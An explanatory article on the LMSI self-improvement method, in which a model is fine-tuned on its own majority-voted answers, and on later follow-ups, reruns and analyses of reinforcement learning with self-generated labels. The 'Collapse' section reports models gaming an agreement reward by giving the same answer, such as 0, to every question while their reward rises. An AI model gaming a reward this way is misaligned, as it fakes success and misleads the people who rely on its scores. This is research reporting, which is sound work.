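# "Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" (Huang et al., 2022) and training a model on its own answers

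## How a language model can make its own training data

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, by Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), describes a language model that answered reasoning questions better after further training on its own answers. The researchers gave the model questions without an answer key and treated its most frequent answer to each question in 32 attempts as the correct one. They call both the method and the resulting model LMSI, short for "Language Model Self-Improved".

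Two of the seven authors, Jiaxin Huang and Jiawei Han, were at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The other five were at Google, where Huang did the work as an intern. The paper first appeared anonymously in the autumn of 2022 on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review. At least one reader concluded that it came from Google, because the model had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), the same as Google's PaLM. A version with names followed on the preprint server arXiv on 20 October 2022. The peer-reviewed version, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, came out in December 2023 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. It has the same algorithm as the arXiv version but softens one claim about the model's confidence.

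### Terms

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, the system draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Before each draw, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the sampling temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature near zero almost always yields the most likely token, while a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At any temperature above zero, the model can answer the same question differently each time, and LMSI depends on that variation.

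Most of a model's ability comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing an input with the output the model should produce. When the input is a question, the desired output normally comes from a label, which is a known correct answer supplied from outside the model. Labels cost money, particularly when people also have to write out the reasoning, and Huang and colleagues wanted to fine-tune a model without them.

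A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A few-shot prompt can elicit one by placing a few examples with worked solutions before the new question. Appending "Let's think step by step" can also elicit one. A reasoning path is one sampled chain of thought together with its final answer.

The majority answer is the final answer a model gives most often when sampled many times on the same question. Xuezhi Wang, one of the paper's seven authors, had introduced this technique with other colleagues earlier in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The usual intuition is that different mistakes seldom lead to the same number, whereas sound reasoning converges on one answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% before any fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues expect their method to work because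 of this gap. Since the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt, the model can learn from it to improve its single attempts.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the rewarded outputs more probable. Here the reward is a score of 1 or 0, so training shifts the model towards outputs that scored 1.

### From a question to training samples

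The starting materials are a pre-trained model, a set of questions with the labels left out, and a few worked examples for the prompt (eight human-written ones, in the case of GSM8K). For each question the researchers sample 32 reasoning paths at a temperature of 0.7. A simple parser picks out whatever follows the words "The answer is". Write yᵢⱼ for the answer at the end of path j on question i, and m for the number of paths. The majority answer ỹᵢ is then

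ỹᵢ = argmax over yᵢⱼ of Σₖ I(yᵢⱼ = yᵢₖ), with k running from 1 to m,

where I equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. The sum counts the votes for a candidate answer, and the argmax picks the candidate with the most. Dividing the winner's votes by m gives the confidence, a number between 0 and 1.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant bill. Stefan's family orders a $10 appetizer and four entrees at $20 each, then tips 20% of the total. How much do they spend? One sampled path adds 10 and 80 to get 90, then multiplies by 1.2 to get 108. Another omits the appetizer, adds a 20% tip of 16 to 80, and gets 96. A third calculates the tip separately, 0.2 × 90 = 18, and adds it to 90, which also gives 108. Two of the three paths reach 108, so it is the majority answer, with a confidence of two thirds.

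The procedure keeps the two paths that reached 108 as training data and discards the one that reached 96. The answer 108 is correct, but the procedure doesn't check that. The two paths it keeps handle the tip differently, so fine-tuning shows the model more than one way to reach the same answer.

Each surviving path then becomes four training samples, which differ in what the model sees and what it has to produce:

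- worked examples and the question as input, with the full reasoning and answer as output;
- the same examples with their reasoning removed, and only the bare answer as output;
- the question alone followed by "Let's think step by step", with the full reasoning as output;
- the question alone, with only the bare answer as output.

The mixture is meant to keep the model from overfitting to one style of prompt. If the training data contained reasoning only after worked examples, the model might not produce reasoning without them.

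With 32 paths and four formats, each question can yield at most 128 training samples, and only if all 32 paths reach the same answer. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so it can yield at most a little under a million samples. Fine-tuning runs for 10,000 steps of 32 samples each, or 320,000 samples in total, so on GSM8K the model would train on at most about a third of a full pool. The main experiment goes through this process once, and the fine-tuned model does not answer the questions again to produce new training data.

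Huang and colleagues compare the procedure to distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In LMSI the teacher and the student start as the same network. The teacher's only advantage is that its answer to each question is chosen by majority vote from 32 samples.

### How much a doubtful answer counts

Huang and colleagues call their training targets "high-confidence" answers, but they set no minimum confidence for questions from the training sets. They keep the most common answer however narrowly it wins. Doubtful answers therefore stay in the data, but with less weight, because only the paths that reached the winning answer are included and each becomes four samples. A question on which 30 paths agree supplies 120 samples, while one whose winning answer had only 8 votes supplies 32.

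Weighting questions by votes can raise the expected share of paths that end in a correct answer. As an invented example, suppose that an answer with confidence c has exactly probability c of being right, and take only those two questions, with confidences of 30/32 and 8/32. If each contributed one path, the expected share of correct paths would be 59%. With 30 paths from the first and 8 from the second, it would be 79%. In general, weighting by votes changes the expected share from the average of c to the average of c² divided by the average of c, which is never lower.

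This method assumes that a model is more likely to be correct when its sampled answers agree. If agreement were unrelated to correctness, weighting by votes would not improve the training data, and if the model were most consistent where it was wrong, weighting would make the data worse than an unweighted sample.

The method depends on the relation between confidence and correctness, which Huang and colleagues examined on the GSM8K training questions. They grouped the questions by confidence and plotted the share of majority answers that were correct at each level. They needed the answer key for this plot but did not use it to select the training data. More confident answers were more often correct. Wrong majority answers tended to have fewer reasoning paths leading to them, so Huang and colleagues conclude that these answers add little noise to the training set.

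In the 2022 version, Huang and colleagues called the confidence "well calibrated", which would mean that about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The caption in the 2023 version is more careful. It cites work by Saurav Kadavath and others, according to which language models are "not perfectly-calibrated", calibration improves with size, and models above 10 billion parameters are reasonably calibrated on some tasks. This weaker claim makes little difference to the method, because weighting by votes only needs confidence and correctness to rise together. But it does suggest that a small model would be a poor candidate, as Huang and colleagues accept.

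The plot covers only one dataset, and that dataset suits the method. The answer to a word problem can be any number, so wrong paths tend to reach different answers, and a wrong winner usually has few votes. Other datasets in the experiment were multiple-choice or asked the model to pick one of three relations between two sentences. If all 32 paths end in one of three options, the winner has at least 11 votes even when the model is guessing, so a wrong winner cannot get as little weight as it can in arithmetic. Readers would need to see the same plot for those tasks before assuming the weighting works as well there.

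Voting also doesn't correct a mistake that most paths share. If 30 of 32 paths on the restaurant problem had left out the appetizer, the wrong total would have entered the training data with nearly the maximum weight.

Huang and colleagues apply a confidence cutoff in one variant, meant for cases where even questions are scarce. They string together a few existing questions in random order, let the model continue the text with new questions, and keep only the new ones whose majority answer has high confidence. This stricter rule makes sense here because a generated question may be garbled or have no answer, and disagreement among the model's answers is some sign of that. In another variant, the model also writes the worked examples for the prompt, starting from "Let's think step by step", so people don't have to write them.

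### Self-training and STaR

Training a model on its own predictions, known as self-training, was an old idea by 2022. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) traces it from Scudder in 1965 and Yarowsky in 1995 to deep-learning methods of 2020 such as Noisy Student. Developers train a model on a limited set of labelled examples, use it to predict labels for a larger unlabelled set, and train again with those predictions, called pseudo-labels, added to the data. DeepMind used this method for AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures. It first trained a network on experimentally determined structures, then used the network to predict structures for about 350,000 other protein sequences. It kept the confident predictions and trained again from scratch on a mixture of those and the experimental structures.

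*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is closer to LMSI and came out seven months before it. It also fine-tuned a language model on reasoning the model had written itself, but kept only the reasoning paths that ended in the known correct answer. The model, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, attempted every question in a training set, was fine-tuned on the correct paths, and then attempted the questions again. This cycle continued until accuracy stopped rising. Each round of training restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting.

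Without a change, the loop stalls because questions the model never solves never enter the training data. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by putting the correct answer in the prompt as a hint after a failure and having the model write reasoning that led to it. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to explain why that answer fits. They then remove the hint from the training sample, so it reads as though the model had found the answer unaided.

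They also showed how close this is to reinforcement learning. Let the reward be 1 when the model's answer ŷ matches the label y and 0 otherwise. The direction in which training should change the model to raise its expected reward, summed over the questions, is

∇J = Σᵢ E[ I(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ],

where xᵢ is the question, r̂ᵢ the sampled reasoning and p the probability the model gives to that reasoning and answer. Whenever the answer is wrong, the factor I is zero and the path contributes nothing. Throwing away the failed paths and fine-tuning on the rest therefore approximates a step of reinforcement learning. The approximation is rough, since STaR takes only the likeliest path for each question and makes several updates on the same batch of data.

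The same factor describes how LMSI selects its data if the majority answer ỹ replaces the label y. This substitution is the main difference between the two methods. It lets LMSI use any set of questions, including ones nobody has answered, but LMSI cannot identify which questions the model gets wrong. With true labels, STaR can identify those questions and give the model extra help on them.

LMSI's mechanism is mostly that of self-training, which belongs to the decades-old family of semi-supervised learning methods. An early complaint was that LMSI had simply renamed semi-supervised learning as self-improvement. The quick reply was that semi-supervised learning starts from some labels, while LMSI fine-tunes on none. That is true of the fine-tuning data, but the prompt contains a few problems with human-written solutions, which are effectively labels. Huang and colleagues discuss self-training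 in their October 2022 text, where the novelty they claim is in obtaining the pseudo-labels by sampling chains of thought and taking a vote. In classical self-training, a model must learn from a labelled set before its predictions are good enough to train on. PaLM was already competent from pre-training, so a prompt with eight worked examples was enough to begin.

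## What the experiment on PaLM found

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM separately on the training questions of each of six benchmarks, then tested it on other questions from the same benchmark. GSM8K consists of math word problems. DROP has questions about a passage that require some counting or arithmetic, such as how many years an organisation existed. ARC-c and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice tests of school science and common sense. In ANLI-A2 and ANLI-A3, the model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or could be true or false given the first.

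The table gives two percentages. Single-answer accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when it reasons through each one once. Voted accuracy is the share it gets right using its most common answer from several attempts.

| Benchmark | Single answer, before | Single answer, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
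| ARC-c | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

After training, a single attempt was almost as accurate on GSM8K as a full vote before training, and more accurate on OpenBookQA and both parts of ANLI. Voted accuracy rose less than single-attempt accuracy. Its 1.1-point gain on ARC-c could be due to chance, since Huang and colleagues give no margins of error. A high starting score doesn't fully explain that small gain, because OpenBookQA started higher and gained 4.4 points.

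A reviewer of the paper asked whether the untrained model could have caught up by voting over more attempts, a question reproduced in *ReviewScore* (2025), a study of peer review. Huang and colleagues did not test more than 32 attempts in their comparison, but catching up looks unlikely. Both models' accuracy on GSM8K levelled off at about 15 attempts, and the trained model with five attempts beat the untrained model with 32.

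The 2022 experiment still matters for the difference between PaLM's scores before and after training, but the scores themselves are out of date. In October 2022, Huang and colleagues described their results on ARC, OpenBookQA and ANLI as state-of-the-art level. By July 2026, a model with 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of PaLM's size, got 89.3% of single attempts right on MATH500, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*).

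### Further tests

To see whether the training helped on other tasks, Huang and colleagues trained one model on the self-generated data from all six benchmarks and measured its single-answer accuracy on benchmarks outside that set. Accuracy rose most on benchmarks that closely resembled the training tasks. On MNLI, which has the same kind of question as ANLI, it rose from 72.0% to 81.8% on one test set and from 74.0% to 82.2% on the other. On ANLI-A1, it rose from 68.8% to 79.2%.

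Huang and colleagues describe three benchmarks as very different from anything in the training data, and the gains there were modest. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQUA, a set of algebra problems, and from 75.3% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge. On RTE, another test of whether one statement follows from another, it rose from 79.1% to 80.1%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model's overall reasoning ability improved. The results fit a narrower reading at least as well, that the model became much better at the kinds of question it was trained on and slightly better at others.

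Another test varied the format of the training data. Single-answer accuracy on GSM8K was 73.5% with all four formats, 69.4% with only the format that puts worked examples before the question and reasoning in the output, and 61.6% without the two formats that contain written reasoning. Most of the 17-point gain therefore depended on the written reasoning.

When the model wrote its own training questions, starting from ten real GSM8K ones, single-answer accuracy rose to 66.2% and voted accuracy to 78.1%. These gains were about half of those from the real training questions. The paper also highlights a score of 74.2% on GSM8K, achieved by prompting and voting without human-written examples or fine-tuning.

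Smaller models improved when fine-tuned on the large model's answers. The single-answer accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K rose from 5.0% to 33.4%. A 62-billion-parameter version went from 29.7% to 57.4%, just above the 540-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning. But these models learned from a much stronger one, so the result is not evidence that a small model can improve itself.

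The gains almost disappeared when Huang and colleagues applied their method to UL2, a smaller public model with 20 billion parameters. Voted accuracy rose from 6.4% to 7.9% on GSM8K and from 54.7% to 54.9% on ARC-c, while single-answer accuracy on ANLI-A2 fell from 35.9% to 35.4%. They attribute the difference to size, though UL2 also has a different architecture and one comparison can't separate the two. A more direct reason may be that UL2 had little to gain from imitating its own voted answers. Before any training, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points but UL2's by only one, from 5.4% to 6.4%.

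### Limits of the experiment

The main experiment ran for one round, so it doesn't show whether a second round would have helped. It also relied on people more than the title suggests, because they wrote the worked solutions in the prompts and the training questions, which came from the same benchmarks as the test questions.

A smaller weakness affects the voted scores but not the single-answer ones. Before training, the vote used a sampling temperature of 0.7, taken from earlier work. After training it used 1.2, which Huang and colleagues picked because it gave the best results of four settings on the GSM8K and DROP evaluation questions. They suspect that the trained model needs a higher temperature because its outputs vary less. Choosing the setting on the evaluation data inflates the trained model's scores, but probably not by much. All four settings gave accuracies of roughly 80% to 83%,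 so even the worst would have left GSM8K well above its 74.4% before training.

Huang and colleagues don't report results for a model trained the same way on correct answers, so their results don't show how much more accurate PaLM would have become with an answer key. Outside researchers also could not repeat the experiment on PaLM because it was a closed model.

### Reruns on open models

Several groups have since run LMSI on much smaller open models, usually as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results.

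*ReGenesis* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2024) used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, single-answer accuracy rose from 44.0% to 51.8% and voted accuracy from 60.0% to 62.3%. But voted accuracy fell from 80.6% to 71.7% on ARC-c and from 56.2% to 50.8% on ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning. Across five benchmarks, voted accuracy rose by an average of 1.02 points because of a large gain on one arithmetic benchmark, NumGLUE.

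The losses on multiple-choice questions fit the concern that a wrong answer can easily collect many votes when there are few options. Peng and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the 2022 paper, keeping only the reasoning paths that reached the correct answer. Using the answer key made a large difference for this model, raising the average gain to 6.26 points and removing most of the loss on ARC-c.

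Even on GSM8K, some of the gain from fine-tuning apparently came from making the model respond as it already could with a better prompt. Peng and colleagues tested their models without worked examples in the prompt. When they added three examples, the model without fine-tuning got 68.3% of single attempts right, more than the fine-tuned model got by voting without examples.

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, saw larger gains on Llama3-8B. Accuracy rose from 7.0% to 27.9% on GSM8K but stayed at about 32% on OpenBookQA. However, the starting scores are suspiciously low. On ANLI-A2, where guessing among three options would give about 33%, the model scored 14.6% before this training and 22.6% after. Scores that far below chance suggest that many outputs contained no usable answer, so part of the improvement may have come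 from the model giving more answers in a usable form.

In a harder test of LMSI, Gkountouras and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a recent 4-billion-parameter model, on 83 competition problems and tested it on the same problems. Single-answer accuracy rose from 66.0% to 66.5%. After three passes, with new answers generated before each, it reached 68.3%. This is not a close repeat of the PaLM experiment, because the training set was tiny and they dropped questions on which the majority answer had less than half the votes.

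Majority answers can work better with other training methods. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports an average gain of 6.14% on several Qwen2.5 models when its fine-tuning method uses majority answers in place of correct ones, slightly less than the gain with correct answers. So the basic idea works outside Google, but none of these reruns reproduced PaLM's broad gains or used a model of comparable size.

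### How a model can surpass the vote it learned from

The method was designed to raise single-answer accuracy, and it did, but the rise in voted accuracy is more puzzling. A model that perfectly copied the old majority answers would score 74.4% on GSM8K, yet the trained model's vote reached 82.1%. If training only made each question's most common answer more likely, which researchers call sharpening, the wrong majority answers would stay in place and voted accuracy would not rise.

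Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. The last author, Jiaxin Huang, led the 2022 paper. They argue that questions should not be considered one at a time, because the model uses the same parameters for every question and each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, almost all of the change in the model's output on a question came from the other questions, and less than 1% came from its own label.

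A single wrong label therefore does little damage, but many wrong labels can do harm if they push the parameters in the same direction. Suppose a model makes a different mistake on each of 50 word problems. Those mistakes push the parameters in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while the correct labels reinforce one another because sound arithmetic is useful on many problems. If the model instead forgot the tip on every restaurant bill, the effects of its errors would add up.

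Wilson and colleagues put this into a formula. Let R be the size of the part of the update that points away from the update true labels would give, divided by the size of that true-label update. Then

R² = εa² · [1 + (εB − 1)p] / [1 + (B − 1)q],

where B is the number of questions in the batch and ε the share with a wrong majority answer. The ratio a compares the typical size of one question's error with that of one question's correct push. The last two terms measure how well pairs of pushes line up, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones: p does so for the errors and q for the correct pushes.

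In an invented example, 30% of the majority answers are wrong, a = 1 and q = 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (p = 0), R is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.08 with 2,560. If the errors line up as well as the correct pushes do (p = 0.02), R is 0.35 with 256 questions and 0.31 with 2,560. Larger batches reduce the effect of unrelated errors, but they can't bring R below 0.30 when the errors line up this well.

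Wilson and colleagues examined which case applies in practice, using five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they used the same responses to compute two updates, one based on majority answers and one based on true answers. After correcting for noise from the limited sample of questions, they could not distinguish the directions of the two updates on any of the models. The errors were no more aligned than those from a purely random reward.

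Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the true scores. Flipping up to 30% of them at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, changed it substantially. Agreement with the true-label update was measured on a scale from −1 (opposite direction) to 1 (same direction). On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rule reduced agreement to 0.29 when 20% of the scores were flipped and to −0.13 at about 30%. These figures describe only a single update, since Wilson and colleagues did not train models on the corrupted scores.

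A later experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority answers and, separately, on true ones. It tested the model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH500, none of which were meant to be in the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on majority answers, it was right on 13 of those 66, or about 20%, compared with 7% by chance from drawing new samples. Three of the other 68 problems went from right to wrong. The model's majority answers therefore improved on problems outside the training set, as they had for PaLM.

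True labels still had a clear advantage over majority answers. On all of MATH500, voted accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority answers and to 84.5% with true labels. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with majority answers and 26.2 with true labels. Wilson and colleagues found that doubling the batch size did not close the gap in voted accuracy, so scattered errors within a batch are probably not the cause. They also found that the errors of successive steps were slightly aligned, which would let a small bias build up over a long training run.

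This could plausibly explain the 2022 result, but it doesn't test it directly. Wilson and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which the model answers new questions at every step and its current votes supply the labels. LMSI took all its labels from the original model before fine-tuning began. That difference may matter, because when Wilson and colleagues used the original model's votes to label the responses of a model 20 steps into training, the labels were nearly as accurate as current ones but produced only 63% of the push in the true-label direction, compared with 98% for current labels. The argument about shared parameters applies to fine-tuning too, but how completely the errors cancelled in PaLM is unknown.

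Gkountouras and colleagues provide further evidence that a model can do better than its own majority vote. Their method, CANON, samples 32 solutions to each question from the model and selects one that reached the majority answer. A frozen copy of the model, given that solution as a reference, then computes next-token probabilities at every position in the model's own attempts. Training moves the model towards those probabilities without giving it the reference. The model therefore gets guidance at every token, including in attempts that reached a different answer.

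On the same 83 competition problems where LMSI had barely helped, CANON raised single-answer accuracy from 66.0% to 76.5% and voted accuracy from 83.1% to 85.5%. Before training, the model failed 12 of the problems in all 32 attempts. After training, it solved four of those 12 at least once in 32 attempts. On two sets of 30 harder problems, the number it solved at least once rose from 17 to 20 and from 14 to 19.

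A model that fails a problem 32 times might still solve it on rare occasions. Gkountouras and colleagues therefore drew 64 new samples per problem on the set of 83, and the trained model still solved more problems at every number of attempts. But the model had trained on these same problems, though without their answers. When they trained it on 339 other problems instead, single-answer accuracy on one of the 30-problem sets rose from 32.5% to 41.7%, while voted accuracy ended lower than it started. That drop may be noise because the set is so small, but the evidence that training improves voted accuracy on unseen problems is still weaker than the evidence that it improves single-answer accuracy.

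The benefit also depended on how good the original vote was. Across 1,493 cases from several models and benchmarks, single-answer accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was right but had less than half the votes. In the 41 cases where a wrong answer had at least half the votes, accuracy fell by 3 points.

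## What happens when the training is repeated

The 2022 experiment stopped after one round, but its GSM8K scores hint that a second round would have had less room to improve the model. LMSI works by closing the gap between the model's accuracy when it votes over many answers and its accuracy with a single answer. Before training, that gap was 17.9 points (74.4% against 56.5%). After one round it was 8.6 points (82.1% against 73.5%), so the model had about half as much left to learn from its own vote. This comparison is only illustrative, because the two votes used different sampling temperatures.

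A second round of training could still have helped despite the smaller gap between single-answer and voted accuracy. Voted accuracy had risen by 7.7 points, so the second round would have started with better labels. But once all of a model's attempts at a question agree, training on the majority answer can't correct the model if that answer is wrong.

### A new vote at every step

In 2025 two groups applied the idea to reinforcement learning, taking a new vote among the model's answers as the model changed. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's own questions without the answers, which they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of those responses, giving a reward of 1 to each one that matches the label and 0 to the rest. When a question comes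 up again, the updated model's answers are used to produce a new label.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% in single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. Its accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of the improvement probably came from tidier output rather than better reasoning. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the easiest of MATH500's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have reached the limit before giving an answer. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

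Zuo and colleagues report that their method exceeds the starting model's voted accuracy, which they describe as the performance limit of the 2022 method. That description is too strong, since PaLM's single attempts had already passed its original voted accuracy on three of six benchmarks. But the size of the margin was new, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model's single attempts on AMC, another set of competition problems, ending more than 20 points above its original voted accuracy.

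The 7-billion-parameter model could learn a lot from majority votes that were often wrong because a wrong label still gives the right reward to any response with a different wrong answer. On AIME 2024, its first majority answers were right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the most common answer among 64 responses is wrong and appears 11 times, 3 responses are correct, and the other 50 give various other wrong answers. The 11 wrongly get a 1 and the 3 wrongly get a 0, but the 50 correctly get a 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

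That protection lasts only while the model's answers to a question vary. If 60 of the 64 responses later give the same wrong answer and the other four are also wrong, only those four get the right reward. When the most common answer is wrong, the reward therefore becomes less accurate as training makes the model's answers more consistent.

### Collapse

The other group, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), ran the training for longer and on larger sets of questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, they used the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with 32 samples for each question and called the method Self-Rewarded Training. They tested it on competition problems outside the training data and compared it with reinforcement learning on true labels.

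Early in training, the self-trained model did about as well as the model trained on true labels. With 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, or 919 from past AIME competitions, it essentially matched the best accuracy reached with true labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, it improved at a similar rate until about 400 to 600 steps, when it reached 75% of the final performance of the model trained on true labels. Its accuracy then fell, while the model trained on true labels kept improving. Accuracy also fell with MATH when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

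The model's own reward jumped at the moment its real accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the question. This behavior maximizes the reward, because a response earns a 1 for agreeing with the others and the surest way to agree is to give one answer to everything.

A model can also collapse while it can still solve problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using the majority answer among its own attempts as the label. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, its final answer was 0 regardless of the question. In one of the paper's two examples, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answers 0. The response earned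 full reward because all the model's attempts had given 0, making it the majority answer.

In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only the models specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting without this kind of failure. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. They prevented this by first training the model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on written-out reasoning. They had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so the fix relied on labels at an earlier stage.

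Researchers often call this failure "model collapse", but Ilia Shumailov and others used that term for a different problem, which occurs when each generation of a model trains on the unfiltered output of the last. Sampling misses some rare material each time, so the next model never trains on it and the output gradually narrows. That process involves no reward, whereas the damage in Self-Rewarded Training comes from over-optimizing a reward for agreement. Shafayat and colleagues leave open how much of the earlier research applies to it.

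### The arithmetic of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (the first author is Audrey Huang, not Jiaxin), give sharpening a formal definition. They start from a self-reward, a score for a response y to a question x that depends only on the original model. Sharpening is any process that tilts the model towards responses with higher scores. A fully sharpened model would give, for every question,

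ŷ(x) ≈ argmax over y of r(y | x),

where r is the self-reward. Their simplest example is the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the whole response. In majority voting, the score is whether the response ends in the most common answer.

Training a model on its own answers cannot add information that the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues argue that it can still help because some of the information a model contains is hard to extract. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be computationally intractable. Sharpening does some of that search during training, so the model gives a better response at the first attempt. It works only if high-scoring responses really are better. Their guarantee for fine-tuning on the highest-scoring samples also requires the original model to be likely enough to produce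 good responses that sampling will find them. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores the range of possible responses can avoid that requirement.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what repeated voting does to a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer. Training tries to raise the reward but pays a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the current model. The best trade-off multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. Since the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for anything else, the new probability is

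p′ = pk / (pk + 1 − p), with k = e^(1/β).

If k = 2, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. If its probability starts at 0.40, it rises to 0.80/1.40, or 0.57, after one round, 0.73 after two, and 0.84 after three. Real training takes only part of each step, so the probability rises more slowly.

The formula doesn't use the correct answer. If the favoured answer is right, three rounds of training raise the model's accuracy on this question from 40% to 84%, but if it is wrong and the right answer started at 30%, they cut accuracy to 8%. The model's agreement with itself rises by the same amount in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from the reward.

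He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 if training keeps raising it and the majority answer never changes. Accuracy on the training questions would then settle at the original voted accuracy, which is usually an improvement. Their checks support the assumption that the majority answer stays the same, but it can fail when a model trains on many questions together, because all of them change the same parameters. The change can help, as in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, where some wrong majority answers became right. But in the worst collapses, the model answers 0 to everything, so its majority answer must have changed on nearly every question. Sharpening each question separately can't explain this, so the model must have learned a shortcut that works across questions.

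The experiments in the same paper are fairly consistent with this account. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems, using majority answers as labels. At first this matched or beat training on true labels, but later the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the batch size and the penalty for moving away from the original model, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

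To test the effect of training on a single question, they trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 MATH500 problems. The reward was the model's confidence in its whole response instead of a vote. The model's most likely response went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model just became more confident in what it already favoured.

They then trained the model separately on six problems where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Each time, it began to answer two unseen problems correctly. These were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs, so the result is weak evidence that the model learned from mistakes. It was already close to solving them, and a general push towards confidence was apparently enough. A broader test gives somewhat better evidence, because training on 32 problems whose majority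 answers were almost all wrong still raised accuracy on two separate sets of competition problems.

### When the model also writes the questions

All of these methods need people to supply the questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed that requirement too. Jiaxin Huang is among the authors. They make two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger's main reward for a question is

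1 − 2 |p̂ − ½|,

where p̂ is the share of the Solver's answers that match its majority answer. A question on which five of ten answers agree earns the full 1, while one on which nine agree earns 0.2. A separate penalty discourages near-duplicates.

In each round of R-Zero, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver then trains on its majority answers, but only for questions where three to seven of the ten answers agreed. R-Zero drops questions with more agreement as too easy, whereas LMSI gave them the most weight, so the labels R-Zero trains on are less certain.

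VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of the labels, judged against a much stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, as the questions became harder. Over the same three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.9%. Its score declined after that. A version with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, and larger models generally improved for more rounds before declining. Falling label accuracy is an obvious possible cause of the declines, but it can't fully explain them, since the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round with more than a third of its labels wrong.

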